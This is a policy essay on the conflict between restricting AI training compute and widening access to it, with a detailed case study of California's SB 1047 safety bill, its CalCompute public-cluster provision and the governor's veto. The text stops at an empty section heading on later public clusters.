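# Restricting AI compute and sharing it: the political conflict and the attempts to do both

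## Compute, the proposals to restrict it and the demands to share it

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies wire together by the thousand in data centres. People who worry about the dangers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, want governments to cap, license or track the very large amounts of compute used to train them. Universities, open-source developers, smaller and poorer countries and many AI ethics advocates want compute spread more evenly, a demand known as compute equity. The two groups have different concerns but are arguing over the same chips, and in the last few years their demands have appeared in the same bills, trade rules and summits.

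### What a training run is and what it costs

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights. To train it, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model and keeps adjusting the numbers so that its outputs improve. All of this is arithmetic, and the unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The compute of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second. So:

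training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of that peak reached in practice × seconds of running time

For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The newer H100 is about three times as fast and peaks at 990 trillion FLOP per second, so the A100's peak is roughly 330 trillion. If chips reach 30 per cent of their peak, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) assume in a similar calculation in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, each A100 delivers about 100 trillion. Over 95 days, 25,000 of them would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25, but it also worked from hardware and duration, so its estimate is not an independent check.

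Training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more are still rare. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level through mid-2025, plus 22 more that it could not rule out. When a developer publishes nothing, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The first model it places above 10^26 FLOP is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, and it expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 if trends hold. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but there may be larger ones because developers increasingly keep the figure private.

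They are rare mainly because of the cost. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that renting the compute for a 10^26 run would cost at least $100 million. That looks low. The inputs in their footnote ($5.60 an hour for each H100, running at 30 per cent of peak) give about $100 million for a run the size of GPT-4 and a little over $500 million for 10^26. Chips have become cheaper per operation since then, but developers have scaled up faster than prices fell.

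A company that trains a very large model also gives up other uses of the chips in the meantime. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips and probably more. He estimated at the time that OpenAI had around 500,000 in total, so one run would have tied up about half of them for three months, while the company also needed them for experiments and for inference, the running of finished models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that by 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute roughly evenly between research and inference. A rule on training runs therefore covers only part of what the big companies do with their hardware.

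### Caps, licences and tracking

A compute cap bans training runs that use more than a set number of FLOP. A government could set the cap in law and punish violations, but Sastry and eighteen co-authors also describe ways to build the limit into the hardware or the market. Chipmakers could restrict the networking between chips, so that nobody can join enough of them together to exceed the cap. Regulators could limit how many AI chips factories produce each year. Governments could also buy most of the leading chips and release them at a chosen pace, much as some states manage oil reserves. The co-authors do not recommend these measures, and they differ widely on which of them, if any, would be desirable.

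A licensing requirement keeps large training runs legal but makes developers get permission first. The regulator can then demand safety tests or security measures before training starts, when cancelling the run still costs little.

Tracking is the mildest kind of restriction. Developers or cloud companies report large training runs to a regulator, as a US executive order of October 2023 required for runs above 10^26 FLOP. Cloud companies check who is renting large amounts of compute, much as banks must check who their customers are. Some proposals add an international registry of chips. Export controls also depend on tracking chips to their buyers, but they go further by refusing some buyers altogether. Since October 2022 the United States has barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, tightening the rules several times and loosening them in some cases.

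Sastry and colleagues, whose lead authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge, argued that governments cannot rely on punishing people who do harm with AI, and most later proposals to act on compute build on their argument. Running one copy of a finished model takes little hardware, so a regulator cannot find every copy, and thieves or foreign states may hold some of them. Some harms also spread well beyond the place where anyone uses the model, because a design for a pathogen, for example, can be emailed. Rules on use would therefore miss the worst cases, so the state has to act while a developer is still building the model, on the data, algorithms, skilled people and compute that go into it. The paper's case for compute rests on four properties that the other ingredients lack or have only in part.

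Compute can be detected because large clusters use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and the paper cites an estimate that only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute can also be withheld, since whoever holds a chip can cut off a user, whereas nobody can recall a paper or a dataset once people have downloaded it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute can be counted, in chips and in operations per second. Its supply chain was concentrated when the paper appeared and still is more than two years later. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes. Three companies make most of the specialised memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most complex machines the factories depend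 on.

The claim that states can withhold compute has been the weakest of these in practice. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100 chip). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Still, the controls seem to leave China well behind the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which uses the company's own chips, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, according to a report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

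Detection is also limited, because a satellite image can show a data centre without showing whether anyone inside is training a model. Compute is only a stand-in for danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, and Sastry and colleagues concede that rules on compute cannot reach small specialised models of that kind. They add that better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given ability requires, which is a problem for any fixed threshold.

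The argument could support either restricting compute or sharing it, because a state that can see, count and withhold chips can also hand them out. The paper treats both as forms of allocation, "negative redistribution" when a government keeps compute from someone and "positive redistribution" when it makes sure that someone gets it.

### Who asks for access, and for what

Academic researchers mostly want public compute, meaning capacity that a government funds or owns and offers free or cheaply. They want it partly for ordinary research and teaching. Compute in universities has grown far more slowly than in industry, and Sastry and colleagues name this as one cause of professors leaving for companies, which leaves fewer people to train the next generation. Researchers also want to scrutinise companies' claims. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*,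 argues that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies say about their largest systems. Free credits from cloud companies reduce costs but leave scientists dependent on the firm they are studying. He asks only for enough compute for universities to test claims, find risks and develop alternatives. People who favour restrictions have reason to support that demand, since they also want outside testing of frontier models.

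Open-source developers want computing time and the freedom to work without asking permission. They publish the weights of their models, which are then called "open-weight", so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify them. Some of these developers need public machines. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes how the BigScience workshop, a research collaboration, trained its openly licensed language models on publicly granted supercomputers. Most open-source developers work far below the frontier. Almost half of the models in Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, which has data up to 2024, had downloadable weights, and most of those took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP to train. But some open-weight models are much larger. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4. Meta doesn't need subsidised compute, and its interest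 in the debate is the freedom to publish.

Smaller and poorer countries agree that they have too little compute but disagree about how to fix it. *Bridging the Compute Divide A Global Alliance for AI* (2025), the transcript of a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting, records several positions. Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio proposes a buyers' club modelled on GAVI, the alliance that pools money to buy vaccines for poor countries. One body would raise the funds, another would decide what to buy and a third would share it out. He says Brazil need not own the machines, so long as it has access to them. Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecoms regulator, favours building regionally because single governments in Latin America cannot afford the investment, and she doubts that public money will be enough even then. The representative of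 OpenAI, which sells access to its models, says that countries want the benefits of models as much as the hardware.

Others object to relying on compute that someone else owns. The columnist Imran Khalid, writing in the Mail & Guardian in June 2026, argues that a country which hosts foreign data centres without owning the processing power gives up electricity and water and gains few skills. He adds that poorer countries should not try to build general language models from scratch. Governments fear relying too much on foreign providers, and Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes a market of American companies selling them products meant to reduce that reliance. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* focuses more on the risk that graduates who cannot get compute at home will move abroad.

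AI ethics advocates focus on harms to workers, minorities and the public from AI already in use, and on the power of the companies behind it. Compute interests them because whoever controls it sets terms for everyone else. Marciniak makes this argument in terms of European fundamental rights. Cloud companies decide through their contracts which research may run and whose accounts to suspend, and the people affected often have no appeal. Garrido-Merchán proposes a commons, in which the communities that depend on a pool of compute help make and enforce its rules. Neither argument directly implies a need for more chips. Marciniak also describes how data centres strain the Irish electricity system and compete for water in Santiago, and an advocate with those worries may want less compute overall and more say in its use. On that point, this group is closer than the other three to the supporters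 of caps.

### How large the gap is

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives the total only as "more than 15 million", and the H100-equivalent is based on peak 8-bit speed, which may not match performance on real workloads.

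*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), from researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States, 15 per cent in China and the remaining 10 per cent in other countries.

Newspapers often use a simpler number. Khalid writes that only 32 countries host advanced, specialised data centres, but names no source. The figure probably comes from an Oxford University census of cloud computing. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the census counted 225 "cloud regions", or clusters of large connected data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had infrastructure for training models. Khalid's figure of 32 may come from an earlier version of the count. The census shows where AI chips can be rented, so it would miss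 a country whose chips sit in a state or university supercomputer. A country it does include may have no say over the foreign company that owns the machines.

Khalid's other figure, that Africa and Latin America together control less than 3 per cent of global computational capacity, also lacks a source and is harder to trace. Steibel gave the nearest figures at the IGF: Brazil has 1 per cent of the world's data centres, which is half of Latin America's total, and 0.2 per cent of the world's computational power. (He credited the last number to a body that the live captions render as "EA".) That would give Latin America about 2 per cent of the world's data centres. The "3 per cent" may therefore have begun as a share of data centres and later been repeated as a share of compute, in which case the true share of AI compute would be even lower. This is a guess, and the figure can't be relied on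 as a measurement until its origin is found.

Good estimates of computing capacity exist for companies, though the ranges are wide. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under a million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, the former xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that governments and universities hold a shrinking share of AI supercomputing capacity. A university running 1,000 H100s around the clock on a single project, at 30 per cent of peak performance, would need more than two years to train a model the size of GPT-4 and almost eleven years to reach 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's estimated capacity is over 1,700 times that of those 1,000 H100s.

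### Where the demands collide and where they do not

Restricting compute conflicts most clearly with sharing it when a rule denies someone compute outright. Export controls do this by country, so a university in a listed country loses access to the chips whether it wants to build a frontier model or study crop disease. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. A policymaker worried about misuse would prefer to keep compute in states with strong institutions, but those are mostly rich states, so the policy would "disproportionately deny compute to less developed states". A cap on training runs also denies compute, but it does so by size and would affect the richest companies first.

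Rules can also keep compute from people without forbidding them anything, by raising its price or scaring them off. If regulators limited the yearly output of AI chips, prices would rise, and Sastry and colleagues accept that this would most hurt buyers who already struggle to pay. Customer checks add cost and delay, and a threshold that looks high today will cover more of the industry as training runs grow. Liability is a particular worry for developers who publish their models' weights. Researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights anyone could download. If a law made the original developer responsible for such changes, some would stop publishing weights, including developers who never come near the threshold.

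People would still disagree over who decides even if every applicant got chips. Licences and chip reserves both need a body to administer them. Critics of licensing expect large companies to capture such bodies and use them against smaller rivals. Governments outside the few countries that dominate the chip supply chain have a similar worry about states, since those few can decide who gets chips at all. These objections are serious, but those who raise them sometimes overlook that cloud companies and chip designers already hold this power. A restriction changes who holds it and whether anyone can appeal. For ethics advocates and many poorer countries, a seat on the deciding body may matter more than extra chips.

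Restricting and sharing compute may also compete for money and political attention, though the evidence for this conflict is the thinnest. A reporting duty needs a small staff, while 1,000 H100s cost $34 million at their 2022 release price, not counting buildings, networking and electricity. A legislature short of money can therefore pass the restriction and postpone a shared cluster. The effect on attention is harder to measure. A government may adopt one policy, believe it has dealt with AI, and lose interest in the other, or the two together may attract supporters that neither would alone.

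Restricting compute and sharing it are compatible in many cases. Most open-weight models in Epoch AI's older data were trained with a hundredth or a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP, so a duty that starts at 10^26 would not affect their developers. The hypothetical university with its 1,000 chips could not reach that threshold in a decade. Sastry and colleagues themselves recommend excluding small-scale compute and non-AI chips from any controls. They also suggest directing subsidised compute towards defensive work, such as cybersecurity, which both camps can support.

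A cap on the largest runs would not by itself give universities any compute. It might not even free many chips, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. Separation by size also does not help a government that wants its own frontier model, or a buyer whom the rules exclude by country.

### Questions for comparing the cases

A hybrid package is a law, programme or proposal that restricts the largest uses of compute and also widens access to smaller amounts. Such packages can look alike in a press release but work quite differently, so the same questions apply to each.

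- What does it restrict? A duty to report a training run, a ban on the run and a refusal to sell chips affect different people.
- What does it provide? Hours on a public cluster, credits with a private cloud company, chips, finished models and money are all "access", and they leave the recipient with different degrees of independence.
- Who is exempt? A rule may spare people by the size of the run, by type of institution or by country. Only an exemption by size reliably protects a small user wherever that user happens to be.
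- Does each half bind? When the United States set its reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2023, no publicly known model had reached it, and the first in Epoch AI's data came more than a year later. The access half can be just as hollow, if the law says that an agency "may" build a cluster and nobody can hold it to a date.
- Does the access half have money behind it, from whom and for how long? Chips leave frontier training within about four years of release, so a cluster that a government pays for once will need replacing before long.

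## California's SB 1047: safety rules and a public cluster in one bill

Senate Bill 1047 put safety duties on companies that train the most expensive AI models and provided for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Both parts were in the bill when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the California legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for the cluster, calls the bill the first major attempt by any US state legislature to regulate frontier AI development comprehensively.

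### From introduction to veto

Senator Scott Wiener had already proposed a looser framework, SB 294. It would have made AI labs test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to any risks, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. SB 1047 turned similar ideas into detailed requirements, and at first few legislators objected. No one voted against it in the three Senate committees that approved it, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May.

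Opposition to the bill grew in the Assembly. The privacy committee approved it by 8 to 0 in June, the judiciary committee by 9 to 1 in July and the appropriations committee by 11 to 3 on 15 August. SiliconANGLE's *California advances AI regulation bill amid Silicon Valley concerns* (2024) reported that the bill had by then annoyed some in Silicon Valley and some federal lawmakers. The full Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes a day later by 30 to 9. The number of senators voting against the bill had risen from one in May to nine, although Wiener had softened it in the meantime.

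He made the largest changes in mid-August. Nathan Calvin explains them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and they would no longer certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, they would have to take "reasonable care", the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. That is the most common standard in American injury law, and a developer can meet it even if something later goes wrong.

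Three versions of the bill show how much it changed. The Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the text of 20 March in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the June text in its own *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The third version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), went to Newsom.

| | March | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
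| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or likely to match such models on benchmarks | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | As in June |
| Standard before training | Developer rules out hazardous capabilities or adopts safeguards; no training while an unreasonable risk remains | Safeguards and a protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" | Safeguards and a protocol that shows "reasonable care" |
| Overseer | New Frontier Model Division | The same division under a five-member board | Existing Government Operations Agency with a nine-member board |
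| Prices for compute and models | Uniform public price lists | As in March | No rule |
| CalCompute | Department of Technology, with consultants | As in March | University of California if possible, with a 14-member consortium |

### Which models the bill covered

The final text applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and whose compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Developers could estimate the cost themselves, as long as the estimate was reasonable.

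At 2024 prices, the cost test excluded no training run that met the compute test. An H100 running at 30 per cent of its peak performs 10^18 operations in a little under an hour, so 10^26 operations cost $100 million when an H100 rents for about $1.07 an hour, and more at any higher price. The cost test was there for later years. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute threshold annually and could have lowered it, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation. A university that trained a model for $5 million would therefore have stayed outside the law however far the agency lowered the compute threshold.

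Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became a developer with full duties if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The compute threshold was again the harder one to reach, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $157 million at the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed for an H100. Wiener added the $10 million floor in August, and Calvin presents it as protection for open-source developers because no agency could lower it.

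### What developers and cloud companies had to do

Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and when it would order a shutdown, and be specific enough that an outsider could tell whether the company was following it. The company then had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's Attorney General, who could ask for the full version.

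The bill's term "critical harm" covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, as well as other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

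The bill required a developer to assess before release whether its model could cause such harm, and to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. A company that had spent $100 million on compute risked a first penalty of up to $10 million, plus damages.

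The bill required operators of very large clusters, those capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, to check their customers. That is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The operator also had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's machines. Penalties for operators were $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and at most $10 million for a related series. These were small compared with the price of the hardware, since 100,000 H100s cost $3.4 billion at their 2022 release price.

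### How far it restricted compute

The Assembly privacy committee wrote in June that the bill created no licensing regime and did not ban AI above a compute threshold. The same was true of the final text. A developer had to publish its protocol before training, but nobody had to approve it. The only outright ban was on releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, regardless of how many operations had gone into training it. The March version had also barred developers from starting training while such a risk remained, but the committee's summary of the June text does not include that rule.

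Most of SB 1047 did not restrict compute. For developers, the 10^26 threshold only determined who had duties. The customer checks would have tracked compute only loosely, since private companies would have held the records and shown them to the Attorney General only on request. The bill would not have created a state register of chips or training runs. It would also have covered very little at first. The committee described the models it targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and the first model that Epoch AI places above 10^26 FLOP came out five months after the veto.

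The opponents' fears still had some basis. A court would have had to interpret "unreasonable risk" after the event, and a cautious company might have held a model back because it could not predict the ruling. The bill could have slowed releases this way even if it stopped no training runs.

### The CalCompute clauses

In the March and June versions, the Department of Technology was to hire consultants to plan a public cloud cluster called CalCompute. The first objective was to study the safe and secure deployment of large AI models. Wiener's August version placed the project at the University of California "to the extent possible" and broadened its purpose to AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". A consortium of academics, labour representatives, consumer and ethics advocates, and technical experts would design it.

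The California Legislature called for CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with staff to run it and train its users. This would have given researchers more independence than credits with a private cloud company. But the bill didn't specify a number of chips, computing hours or dollars, and its CalCompute section would take effect only if a budget act funded it.

The bill therefore funded nothing. Even with an appropriation, the consortium would only have written a framework, which the Government Operations Agency would have submitted to the legislature by 1 January 2026. The framework had to estimate the cost, suggest sources of money and propose a way of choosing users. Building the cluster would then have required a separate decision and funding. Yet when the Senate passed the bill, Economic Security California Action, the sponsor most interested in CalCompute,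 said the bill "will create" the cluster.

The March and June texts also contained an access measure that needed no public money. Companies selling access to covered models, and operators of large clusters, would have had to publish uniform prices and avoid unlawful discrimination between customers, though cluster operators could still give universities and public bodies free or cheap access. Wiener dropped this measure in August, after start-ups and larger companies complained about unintended consequences. The bill kept its other access provision, the public cluster, which depended on public money.

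### How the two halves came together

In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and lobbying for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund works on catastrophic risks, and Encode Justice is an AI advocacy group founded by teenagers. Economic Security California Action belongs to a progressive network concerned with economic power.

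The best-known account of how they joined forces comes from Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. He credits the economic group with the idea of CalCompute and writes, "Apparently someone made some kind of deal", which put its wish list and the safety movement's into one bill. He supported the bill, and most of his story comes from anonymous people who worked for it. He does not say who made the deal or what each side gave up, and his "apparently" suggests that he wasn't sure. His account is useful mainly as evidence that people on the safety side saw CalCompute as another group's request.

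Economic Security California Action announced the CalCompute cluster on 8 February, the day after Wiener introduced the bill, and the March text includes it. CalCompute was therefore part of the original bargain among the sponsors, not a later addition to win over critics, although the August move to the University of California had that purpose.

The group's statements present the safety rules and the public cluster as one argument. Its first press release, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), leads with CalCompute and mentions the safety rules second. In it, the group's director, Teri Olle, says that a handful of companies dominate the AI market and that people with good ideas lack the computing power to pursue them. Her statement on the Senate vote in May, from Economic Security California Action (2024), begins with companies' interests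 and profits, then discusses preventive safety rules, and then describes CalCompute as a resource for people without "hundreds of millions to invest". But when she urged Newsom to sign the bill, in a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office released, she spoke of holding "Big Tech" accountable and did not mention the cluster.

On this view, the safety rules reduce the power of large companies by making them answerable to the state, and the cluster does so by giving others the means to compete. An organisation that believes this has reason to support the safety rules even without a deal. The safety side's reasons for wanting a public cluster are harder to find, but Wiener offered one in the February press release. He said that wider participation would help align large AI systems with "the values and needs of California communities".

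The coalition behind the bill also had little to do with compute. California Compute lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its supporters, along with more than 120 Hollywood figures. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it, which Alexander attributes mostly to its members' fear that AI would copy their voices and take their jobs. He was surprised to find the left on his side, and quotes an article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* that described the contest as "capitalism versus humanity". He reports that Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 per cent in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. He also quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who feared that safety advocates would become one more part of a general anti-AI movement and suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces.

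### The objections and the replies

Much of the argument concerned open-weight models. According to a hostile summary that Alexander quotes, Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would effectively destroy the open-source AI community. A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so if the law required this, nobody could publish the weights of a covered model.

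The Assembly privacy committee had already answered that fear in June, saying that developers would need a shutdown capability only for models they controlled. But the committee's summary of the June text was less clear. It defined a full shutdown as stopping training, "a covered model" or the derivatives that a developer controlled, without specifying that the developer had to control the covered model itself. The final text reads "a covered model controlled by a developer", so Li's reading fits the earlier wording better than the bill that Newsom vetoed. The summary that Alexander quotes also notes that Li had founded a billion-dollar start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned loudest against the bill. That gave her a stake in the outcome, but it does not affect whether the text was ambiguous.

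A developer's responsibility for changes other people made to its model was the harder problem. The August amendments narrowed it by making clear that a developer answered only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled". The $10 million floor may have narrowed it further, perhaps by accident, because under the final definitions a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that if someone removed a covered model's safety training for a few hundred dollars, as researchers did with Llama 2 Chat, the resulting copy would be neither a covered model nor a derivative. Still, the developer's protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, and the bill expressly counted the removal of safeguards as one. A company about to publish weights that could help someone build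 a biological weapon would have had good reason to stop. Supporters wanted that, so no redrafting could have settled this part of the dispute.

Among academics, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed the bill along with Li, while Stuart Russell supported it along with Hinton and Bengio. In Congress, California Democrats Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna argued that the bill was too broad and could stifle open-source development. Pelosi's statement and a letter from members of Congress both relied on Li's article.

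Industry groups mostly attacked the idea behind the safety rules. Todd O'Boyle, policy director of the technology lobby Chamber of Progress, said in its *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that legislators were acting on "science fiction fantasies" and should go after real bad actors instead. Eight organisations, among them NetChoice, TechFreedom and the Bay Area Council, asked Newsom to veto the bill. The privacy committee answered that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, and matched procedures that the companies already claimed to follow. This answers complaints about cost better than it answers the charge that the dangers were imaginary, on which the two sides disagreed.

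The largest developers were also split. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, while xAI supported it. Alexander writes that Anthropic hesitated over an earlier version but supported the bill after its sponsors took the company's feedback into account.

### Whether CalCompute moved anyone

The sponsors did hope it would. Calvin lists the cluster's move to the University of California as a concession to open source, alongside the fine-tuning rules, and says it would support open-source and academic researchers who lack large-scale compute. Li works at a university, and Ng and LeCun spoke up for open source, so the cluster was aimed at people like them.

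None of the accounts above names an opponent who softened because of the public cluster. Anthropic is the only organisation they record as changing its position, and it did so after changes to the safety rules. The Chamber of Progress statement doesn't mention the cluster. Votes against the bill rose in both chambers after the August amendments, though probably more because of the outside campaign than anything in the bill's text.

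This is weaker evidence than it may look, because opponents could have dropped complaints without saying so. But CalCompute is unlikely to have won many people over. It had no budget or date, so it could not offset a researcher's worry that the bill would dry up the supply of open-weight models. It did bring the bill a sponsor, Economic Security California Action, which wrote press releases and lobbied the governor. Without CalCompute, the group might only have endorsed the safety half.

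### The open-source argument about power

The complaints about particular clauses reflected a more general one, that rules triggered by compute concentrate power in the companies that already have it. SB 1047 addressed some parts of this argument better than others.

Compliance weighs more on small firms because they pay about as much as large ones for audits, protocols and lawyers. The bill's $100 million floor on training costs dealt with this fairly well, since a company that can spend that much on one training run can also pay an auditor.

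Another fear is that a threshold will reach smaller developers as training runs grow. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have risen only with consumer prices, while developers' spending on training was rising much faster. But the same model gets cheaper to train as chips and algorithms improve, so a small developer that did not try to keep up with the most advanced models would have moved further below the threshold.

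Some opponents also suspected that the big AI companies had designed the bill to shut out competitors. Alexander thinks the opposition of OpenAI, Meta and Google proved this suspicion wrong. Their opposition is good evidence against a plot by those three, but weaker evidence about the bill's effect, because a rule can entrench large companies that never asked for it.

The most serious concern is that the bill could have reduced the supply of open models. Most open-source developers never train a large model from scratch. They adapt one that a rich company has trained, which gives them the benefit of an enormous amount of compute for almost nothing. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, would cost roughly $200 million at $5.60 an hour for an H100. That run was below SB 1047's threshold, but a successor a few times larger would have crossed it. If the law had led Meta to keep such a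 model to itself, thousands of small developers would have lost access to it, even though the size threshold exempted them from any duties under the bill.

Supporters could reply that very few models would be dangerous enough to hold back, and that "reasonable care" allows developers to publish the rest. They could also have offered a substitute: public machines on which universities and open-source groups could train large models. CalCompute was an early step toward this, but training a replacement for even one model, Llama 3.1 405B, would have taken a cluster worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the bill set aside no money.

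### The veto and what it implies for thresholds

In his message, Newsom faulted the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialised models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. California Compute reports a related complaint that the bill regulated models by computational size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

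That complaint is only partly fair. A model's size determined which developers had duties, but the duties depended on what the model could do, and a developer whose tests found no serious danger was free to release the model. The point about small models is stronger, as AlphaFold 2 shows. But Sastry and colleagues think other policies should cover such models, whereas Newsom treated them as a reason to reject the rule for large models too.

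Taken literally, his reasoning points towards a lower threshold, which would work against efforts to share compute more widely. A university running 1,000 H100s at 30 per cent of peak performs 10^23 operations, more than AlphaFold 2 needed, in about four days. A threshold low enough to cover the next AlphaFold would also cover a large part of academic AI research, including most of what people might have done on CalCompute. Because the bill's threshold was high, its safety rules did not conflict with its public cluster.

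Legislators could instead define the covered models by what they can do. The March text did this in part by including models likely to match the 10^26 class on common benchmarks, however little compute they had used. By June, legislators had removed that wording and added the $100 million floor. The privacy committee cited the floor when it called the bill's requirements "not onerous", but the floor also prevented any regulator from covering cheap models. The change suited small developers but left the bill more exposed to Newsom's criticism, and it is hard to see how one definition could have satisfied both them and Newsom.

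A third possibility is to regulate the uses of AI rather than compute. One of Alexander's sources thinks this is what Newsom really meant. If a legal-services firm adapted a general model for paralegal work, for example, the firm would carry most of the responsibility. This approach avoids any conflict with sharing compute, but it does nothing about users who ignore the law. Alexander asks whether a terrorist group that had fine-tuned a downloaded model would comply with California's regulations.

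Alexander does not believe Newsom's stated reason. Opponents had demanded guarantees that small developers would be exempt, and he says that nobody wanted the bill extended to them. None of the objectors above asked for that, so he seems to be right about the politics. He suspects that Newsom was doing a favor for wealthy supporters such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him fight a recall campaign in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. Alexander has no direct evidence of this, and Newsom may also have had real doubts about the bill.

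On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced a group of experts, including Li, to advise on AI rules. His stated reasons for the veto concerned only the bill's safety rules, but it also stopped CalCompute because both were in the same bill. Wiener proposed the cluster again the following year in a narrower bill, SB 53.

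## After the veto: public clusters in California and New York

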